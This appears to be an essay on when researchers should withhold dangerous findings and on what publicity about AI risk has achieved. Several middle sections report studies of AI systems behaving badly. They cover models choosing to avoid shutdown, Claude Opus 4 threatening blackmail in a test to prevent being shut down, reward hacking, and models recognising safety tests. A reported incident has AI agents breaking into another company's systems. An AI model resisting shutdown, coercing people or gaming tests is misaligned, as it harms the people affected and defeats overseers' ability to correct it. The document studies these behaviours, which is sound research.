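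A confidential warning works best when a few people can fix the problem. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that directs internet users to websites. He told the main software companies privately, and in July they released fixes together. The details leaked within two weeks, but anyone who had installed the fix was already protected. Mirror life has no such fix, and those who would have to prevent it include governments and funders all over the world.

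With partial publication, the public learns of the danger but not the method. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on bird flu viruses that researchers had altered to spread between mammals. Officials could not find a workable way to give the full text only to scientists who needed it. The board reversed its advice the following March, after the researchers revised the papers, and the journals published both in full that year. Anyone who holds back part of a paper has to decide who will keep that part and who may read it.

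Keeping dangerous details private is easier for someone who tests AI models. A tester who finds that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon can publish that finding and name the kind of safeguard that failed, but send the questions and the model's answers only to the developer. The developer can then fix the model, and others can ask the developer whether it has done so.

Full publication lets any scientist look for mistakes or work on a defence, including those in countries that any private network would have left out. It is the best choice when a hostile reader couldn't use the information soon, or when protection depends on many people acting.

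### What secrecy costs

Claims kept secret get little outside criticism. Other scientists corrected the first estimates of nuclear winter because they could examine the calculations. If a group announces a danger but says the details are too dangerous to publish, outsiders can't tell whether it has made a discovery, made a mistake or is seeking influence. A company could also withhold an embarrassing safety result by calling it an information hazard, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was being honest.

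Secrecy also takes away people's say in risks they bear. A person who has never heard of a project can't object to it, vote against it or move away. Researchers who can't tell everyone could still tell a body that answers to the public, such as a parliamentary committee, and ask people who don't depend on the project to review the decision. This is a poor substitute for consent, but better than leaving the decision to those who want the project to go ahead.

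People who discover a secret may stop trusting whoever kept it, even on other subjects. In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission assured people living downwind of its Nevada test site that fallout posed no danger. Documents released in the late 1970s showed that officials had played down evidence of harm, and in 1990 Congress apologised and set up a compensation scheme. The commission's false reassurance was worse than silence, but people easily confuse the two once the truth comes out. Researchers who keep a secret should avoid saying anything false to protect it, and should set a date to reconsider whether secrecy is still necessary.

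### Rogue machines in the training data

Researchers may also need to worry about what language models learn from their work. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. Developers then use post-training to make it a helpful assistant. The pretraining text includes *2001*, *The Terminator*, news reports about rogue AI and the research papers that warn of it. If someone tells the model that it is an AI and that engineers are about to switch it off, it may respond as the machines in those texts do. This fits Bostrom's category of template hazard, the risk that people copy a bad role model, perhaps without noticing.

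Alex Turner, then at Google DeepMind, called the idea self-fulfilling misalignment. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment that shows how it might work. Researchers trained a model on statements that a company called Latent makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German, as the statements had described.

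Similarly, Anthropic reported that during training, its commercial model Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because its training data included transcripts that the researchers had published.

### Four models trained on different stories

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the idea in pretraining, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

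One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds, about 9 per cent of the text. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of computer-written documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown. They based some situations on articles, including *AI 2027*, and wrote the extra documents about those same situations. They based the rest on textbooks and wrote no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

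| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and identical post-training did not remove it. When the researchers also instructed the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

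The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. Bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points, to about 50%, on the questions they matched, and had no effect on the others. After post-training, the model with added bad examples chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary web text does some harm. But the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, so the result can't show that stories about villains were responsible.

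Each version also had only one full training run because pretraining is expensive, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two written answers is very different from acting in the world.

### What Anthropic says about blackmail

In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of the email system at a fictional company. The model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down, and it often threatened to expose him. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about 'Evil AI' behind Claude's blackmail threats* gives a rate of up to 96 per cent. In May 2026 Anthropic said it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...".

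*Teaching Claude Why*, the company's technical account by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), also attributes the model's behavior to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations and did not cover tasks where the model acts by itself using tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the model therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when they gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude.

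The researchers then trained experimental models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefit of such documents survived later training.

A remedy's success doesn't establish the cause of a problem, just as aspirin relieving headaches doesn't show that a lack of aspirin causes them. In other experiments, conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma cut misconduct in the tests from 22 per cent to almost nothing, without any fiction. So the gap in training is a better-supported explanation than the science fiction. Anthropic also has some interest in an explanation that partly blames other people's writing.

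### The case against worrying

Critics of *AI 2027* said that publishing the scenario might cause the misalignment its writers feared. AI Futures Project, the writers' organisation, replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It accepts that the effect is real, but thinks it usually requires extremely prominent examples and little or no later training against the behaviour. In the Anthropic experiment it cites, training on documents about reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored) made a model hack rewards more, but every kind of post-training that addressed behaviour sharply reduced this. The organisation is defending its own work, but Tice and colleagues' post-training results for bad examples support its case.

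Another objection is that a capable machine wouldn't need to read about resisting shutdown. Like Russell's coffee robot, it could work out for itself why to resist. If so, removing every story would at most delay the problem.

Turner told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. Models misbehave in ways that closely match what people had predicted online, but he pointed out that the predictions may simply have been right, or that researchers may find only the behaviour they look for.

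*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Evan Hubinger's suggestion that the effect may become much worse once models think of themselves as superhuman, because people have written even more darkly about superhuman machines. Nobody can test this on today's models.

### Publish less, filter, or add better stories?

One author's silence would make almost no difference. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of bad examples to pretraining, roughly the length of 40,000 novels, and this changed the results by six points at most. The older stories would also remain online, and people would lose the warnings that writers withheld.

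Developers can filter the text instead, and the fall from 45 to 31 per cent suggests that this helps. But filters miss things. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that removing harmful actions from computer-written records of AI agents at work did not reduce misalignment in models trained on those records. Chen and Bruce W. (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had more success by having an AI flag problematic examples before training, although the benefit in open conversation was unclear. Both studies concern data used to adjust an existing model, so they are only indirect evidence about filtering novels and news.

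Adding examples of AI behaving well has had the best results so far, and it takes little extra training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them only in the last 1 per cent of initial training, though scores on general ability tests fell by about two percentage points. Many of their documents show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, and a model can't learn from these if developers have removed every mention of misconduct. The added examples did not, however, stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after later training on a narrow set of bad examples.

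There is a stronger case for keeping the details of safety tests out of training data. According to the AI safety group Redwood Research, Claude Sonnet 4 recognised some tests as tests less than 10 per cent of the time, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, mentioned being tested more than 80 per cent of the time, probably because its training had included similar tests. A model that detects it is being tested may behave well only for that reason. Alek Westover of Redwood argues that an AI that has to work out security measures for itself is more likely to make a mistake that exposes it.

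Some researchers who publish details that could help an AI model evade its overseers put an agreed string of characters in their files, so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training. People can still read the details, but the method fails if developers don't check for the string or if somebody copies the text without it. The few details that would help a model most are therefore safer in a confidential report.

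## What have researchers gained and lost by going public?

Researchers who withhold the most dangerous details still have to decide whom to warn about the rest. They can advise officials privately, seek as much publicity as possible, or ask the public to help decide what to do. Going public has helped the field win money, staff and, in September 2026, the attention of the US Congress, although Congress was also reacting to AI agents that had broken into another company's systems. The best-documented drawback is that warnings about AI helped persuade OpenAI's founders to build it.

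### Quiet advice and blunt publicity

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, spent most of its history on the technical problem of making powerful AI safe. It then told its supporters it had concluded that this research had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. In its new communications strategy, MIRI (2024) set out to persuade the major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". Frontier systems are the most capable ones at any given time.

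Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, to stay "well within the Overton window" and not to use up its credibility by "being weird". Their case was reasonable, because an official can take private advice without having to defend a strange idea in public, and opponents have nothing to organise against. But an official can ignore private advice without consequence, and outsiders can't check what the adviser said.

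MIRI replied that plenty of groups already worked this way, and that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but said something milder in public. It expected legislators to bargain a strong law down to a weak one unless they understood that a misaligned superintelligence would kill them and their children. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement had hoped to move their subject further into the Overton window, but MIRI wrote, "we want to shatter it". MIRI accepted that some people would stop inviting it to meetings.

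The strategy included plans for a short book for general readers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a New York Times bestseller, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that developers train a huge network until it performs well, rather than writing its aims into it. The system may therefore end up with aims they did not choose, much as evolution selected people for having children and produced people who use contraception. In their view, a superintelligence with such aims would want resources that people need to live, and would win any conflict over them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty to stop development, enforced by strikes on data centres if necessary. Soares told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he meant "literally everyone on the planet dying" and thought this the most likely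 outcome.

William MacAskill, who also takes the danger seriously, objects that developers will build many weaker systems first and can learn from their failures. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that studying a system too weak to take over reveals little about how one strong enough would behave. MIRI's blunt strategy depends heavily on that answer being right, because if developers can learn as they go, a worldwide shutdown is much harder to justify.

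Other groups try to reach people who would never read such a book. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described campaigners who sponsor social media posts and work with influencers such as Hank Green, an author and YouTube star. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced online creators on condition that 60 per cent of their output during the fellowship dealt with AI's effects on society, such as job losses.

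ControlAI, a campaign group that started in Britain, combines publicity with private briefings for legislators. Its *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence) proposes doing this in many countries. The group says it needs no insider connections, because staff with little or no policy experience started its work with lawmakers. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared its recruitment of British lawmakers with that of eight other campaigns and recommended the group to donors who fear extinction. It credits ControlAI with two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment to a government bill in March 2026. This is good evidence that briefings win supporters, but an amendment is only a proposal until Parliament passes it.

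A commenter on ControlAI's plan doubted that it had identified the right problem. The plan assumes that politicians act badly because they are mistaken and would act well if informed. If they instead face a conflict of interests, informing them won't be enough.

### The right to be told

Neither quiet advice nor a publicity campaign gives the public a say. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) questioned whether the field should be choosing on humanity's behalf. They argued that its methods were "not yet fit for purpose" and might increase harm, partly because people can use a possible catastrophe to justify dangerous exceptional measures. In a 2024 version, they say that a "Techno-Utopian Approach" dominates the field and defines existential risk by the loss of an enormously valuable future, which they say does not reflect what most people value. They call the approach undemocratic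 because it suits elites who are adding to the danger. When they released the original paper, they said that senior scholars had told them privately that criticism could cost researchers their funding.

The democratic argument for going public resembles the argument for medical consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult without permission, even if the operation would help, because the patient's life is at stake. If a few companies are risking everyone's life, everyone is entitled to a say in whether those companies may continue, and people need to know about the risk to have that say. On this view, researchers owe the public a warning even if publicity turns out to be a poor way to change policy.

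The reply is that a distorted warning doesn't meet this duty, because people can't give informed consent based on false information. In September 2026, some readers believed that Anthropic had predicted a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2030, so they were judging a claim that nobody had made. Researchers can also mislead the public if they speak of extinction but mainly want to protect a future in space, because people may then support measures for reasons that the researchers don't share.

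This is a good reason to explain the risk better but a poor reason to stay silent, because people who hear nothing will usually assume there is no danger. Lay people can also correct a distorted picture if they have time. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which biologists combine genes from different organisms. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, feared that it might produce a monster, and the city council asked for a moratorium. The city then appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. They recommended allowing the research with somewhat stricter safeguards than the federal government required, and the council agreed.

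That board had to consider only one laboratory, which the city council had the power to stop. No city can decide whether anyone builds a superintelligence, and few people will spend months on the question. The case still shows that people who start out frightened can avoid a panicked decision if somebody organises the deliberation. Most publicity about AI has raised alarm without leading to deliberation of this kind.

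### Money and staff

Publicity has brought in money, though its effect is hard to separate from that of private persuasion. Elon Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014. The following January, days after the open letter on safe and beneficial AI, he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. The book probably influenced him, but he had also just attended the institute's private conference in Puerto Rico. The foundation Open Philanthropy, for years the field's largest funder, took up AI after its staff studied the subject and talked to researchers, and it would probably have done so without press coverage.

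Attention to the field also doesn't guarantee money for every group in it. The Center for AI Policy was set up to lobby Congress directly for strong safety laws. Its director, Green-Lowe, announced that traditional donors would not fund it and that it would have to close within 30 days unless it found other funders.

The researcher Stephen McAleese estimates that the number of people working full time on AI safety grew from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. The letters of 2023 may have attracted some of them, but ChatGPT appeared just before this growth and would have drawn people to the subject anyway. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the field's most prominent recruits, say that the progress of language models changed their minds. The field would probably have grown without publicity, though perhaps more slowly.

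### The 2023 summit

On 24 May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and an official account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". The extinction statement came out six days later. On 7 June Sunak announced a summit, which was held at Bletchley Park that November. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also set up a government institute to test advanced models.

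The dates suggest that publicity helped, but Sunak had heard the warning in private before the statement appeared, and the G7 countries had already begun talks on AI that May. Governments would therefore probably have met about AI anyway, and publicity more likely affected what they discussed. The diplomatic consensus broke down at the Paris summit in February 2025, where neither Britain nor the United States signed the final declaration. Britain's institute still exists under a new name.

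### What moved Congress in 2026

Three days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Sanger and Volz wrote in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that until that week, many lawmakers had seen AI only as an issue of unpopular data centres. Yet in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models, and more than 1,300 computer scientists had since called for a slowdown.

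This suggests that the attack and the scientists' letter were not enough without Coxon's posts. But Congress is usually away in August, and Coxon posted the day after Labor Day, when Washington returns to work, so lawmakers might have reacted to the attack that week without him. His warning also drew on the attack, and earlier resignations that did not follow a comparable incident had attracted far less notice.

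In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says the attack and the resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He is campaigning for strong regulation, but The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* also attributes new policy efforts to fear of catastrophe and the hacking incidents. Most likely, the attack made the warning credible, and the warning gave people a reason to see the attack as more than a computer crime.

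The evidence is better for some responses than for others. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites people who told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department for AI. Sanders had already made a viral video about superhuman AI with a campaigner by April, months before the attack.

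| Response in 2026 | Evidence that publicity caused it | Probable course without publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order creating voluntary 30-day safety reviews, early summer | None for the September warnings, which came later | The same order |
| California's laws on independent verifiers and auditors, September | Weak, since the legislature had finished with both before Coxon posted | Much the same laws |
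| Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI, September | Weak, since it concerned the attack, though he announced it within days of Coxon's posts | An investigation, perhaps later |
| Bill by Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune, in negotiation in September | Fairly strong, but from unnamed sources | Perhaps no talks before the November election |
| Sanders's bill, 23 September | Fairly strong for campaigners' influence, weaker for Coxon's | Probably no bill for an outright ban |
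| White House accord with six technology executives, 29 September | Moderate, since several of them had just called publicly for a slowdown, but the incidents also put pressure on them | Perhaps separate promises by each company |
| New York City Council hearing, 5 October | Strong for the warnings' place in it, since Coxon testified | Perhaps a hearing on the hacking alone |

The New York hearing also put OpenAI on the record. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that the council's speaker asked executives to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, but that 1, 10 and 20 per cent were all unacceptable. Legislators can hold the company to that answer, which it would have had little reason to give in a private briefing.

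None of the federal responses had produced a binding law by 4 December. The White House accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into legislation. Nat Purser, who works for a group that wants compulsory audits, was more hopeful than a year earlier because the public had become engaged and states were passing laws. That week a new group, Irreplaceable, launched a campaign modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement to halt frontier AI development.

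### How warnings helped to start OpenAI

Critics of the field charge that its warnings drew ambitious people and their money into building AI. Emails made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI support them. On 25 May 2015, three months after calling superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that stopping its development was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation, and they launched OpenAI that December. In a 2017 email, two of OpenAI's co-founders told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do whatever people can.

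Altman had also recommended *Superintelligence* on his blog. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. He may have been teasing a critic, but other evidence supports the point about DeepMind. Its founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a 2010 conference that MIRI helped organise under its earlier name. Anthropic also fits the pattern, since its founders left OpenAI partly over safety and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Cambridge's existential-risk centre, led its first funding round.

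There is strong evidence that warnings influenced who built AI and why, but it is much harder to say whether they made AI arrive sooner. Google already owned DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Somebody would probably have built a system like ChatGPT eventually, but OpenAI released one first and pushed Google to hurry. Without the warnings, the race might have begun later, among companies that cared less about safety.

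Mass publicity is only partly to blame, because the documented influence came from a book, a conference and private conversations. Private advice to rich and capable people may even be riskier, since they, unlike most headline readers, have the means to build what they fear.

Some critics see the same effect in politics. Trump has renamed AI "super intelligence", and Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* argues that officials who adopt the term will stop asking whether to build such machines and ask only how to win the race. The worry is plausible, but Trump already wanted to beat China before he adopted the term.

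### The backlash

On 10 September 2026 a reporter asked Trump whether he was concerned about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, then spoke of the danger of losing the race with China. A few days later he called the fears a hoax, attacked Dario Amodei and said the only guardrails needed were a smart president and the country itself, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). Hinton responded in NDTV's *Trump Doesn't Understand AI, Says Godfather Of AI* that a race to superintelligence, like a nuclear war, would have no winner.

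*The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a hostile article in the newsletter The Dossier, claims that campaigners had met little resistance until they "overplayed their hand" that month. But the resistance began earlier. Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and weeks later Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Publicity probably didn't create their opposition, but it may have hardened it, since a president who has called a danger a hoax will find it harder to act on later.

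The hostility matters because officials anticipate it. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz of a "fear of getting ahead of the president". He said technology executives phoned the president when they heard of a policy they disliked, and that these calls could stop it. His account supports the commenter who thought ControlAI had mistaken a conflict for a misunderstanding. It also shows that advisers who work privately would face opposition even if no campaigner appeared on television.

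Quiet work can also provoke hostility when reporters discover it. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* describes politicians of both parties demanding more transparency about links between the US government's AI safety institute and effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. In May 2026, the Washington Examiner asked in *From effective altruists to MAGA* whether effective altruists were behind Humans First, a conservative campaign for AI regulation. Even unproven suspicions like these can damage an adviser more than open disagreement would.

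Blunt warnings have also reduced researchers' credibility with politicians who might otherwise have helped. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who brought such extreme predictions usually undermined themselves. The same lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, so the damage was limited. We can't tell from one remark how common this reaction is.

The November elections made it clearer how much AI legislation would depend on Republican votes. By Wiblin's figures, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. If all of them backed an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republicans in the House. Hawley's interest shows that some Republicans could be persuaded, and Solender (2026)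 reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill. But liberal and conservative voters' views on extinction have diverged since 2023, and a campaign that sounds like one party's cause could make it impossible to win over 11 Republican senators.

### The other hazards

The Cambridge centre set out to study several hazards, but AI now receives most of the attention. The clearest loss to work on other hazards came in 2021, when the MacArthur Foundation, a leading funder of work on nuclear weapons, announced that it would leave the field. Publicity about AI was not the cause, since the foundation made the decision before ChatGPT existed, after a review found little prospect of reaching its main goal.

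Some organisations did choose AI over other hazards. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, said it would concentrate on AGI because AGI might arrive within a few years. It might have made that judgement about the danger without any press coverage. Similarly, a donor who gives to AI safety because of *Superintelligence* might otherwise have given nothing to work on nuclear weapons. The evidence that publicity about AI took resources from work on other hazards is therefore weak, though the publicity may have influenced which subject young researchers chose. The 2024 warning about mirror bacteria shows that scientists can still get attention for a different danger.
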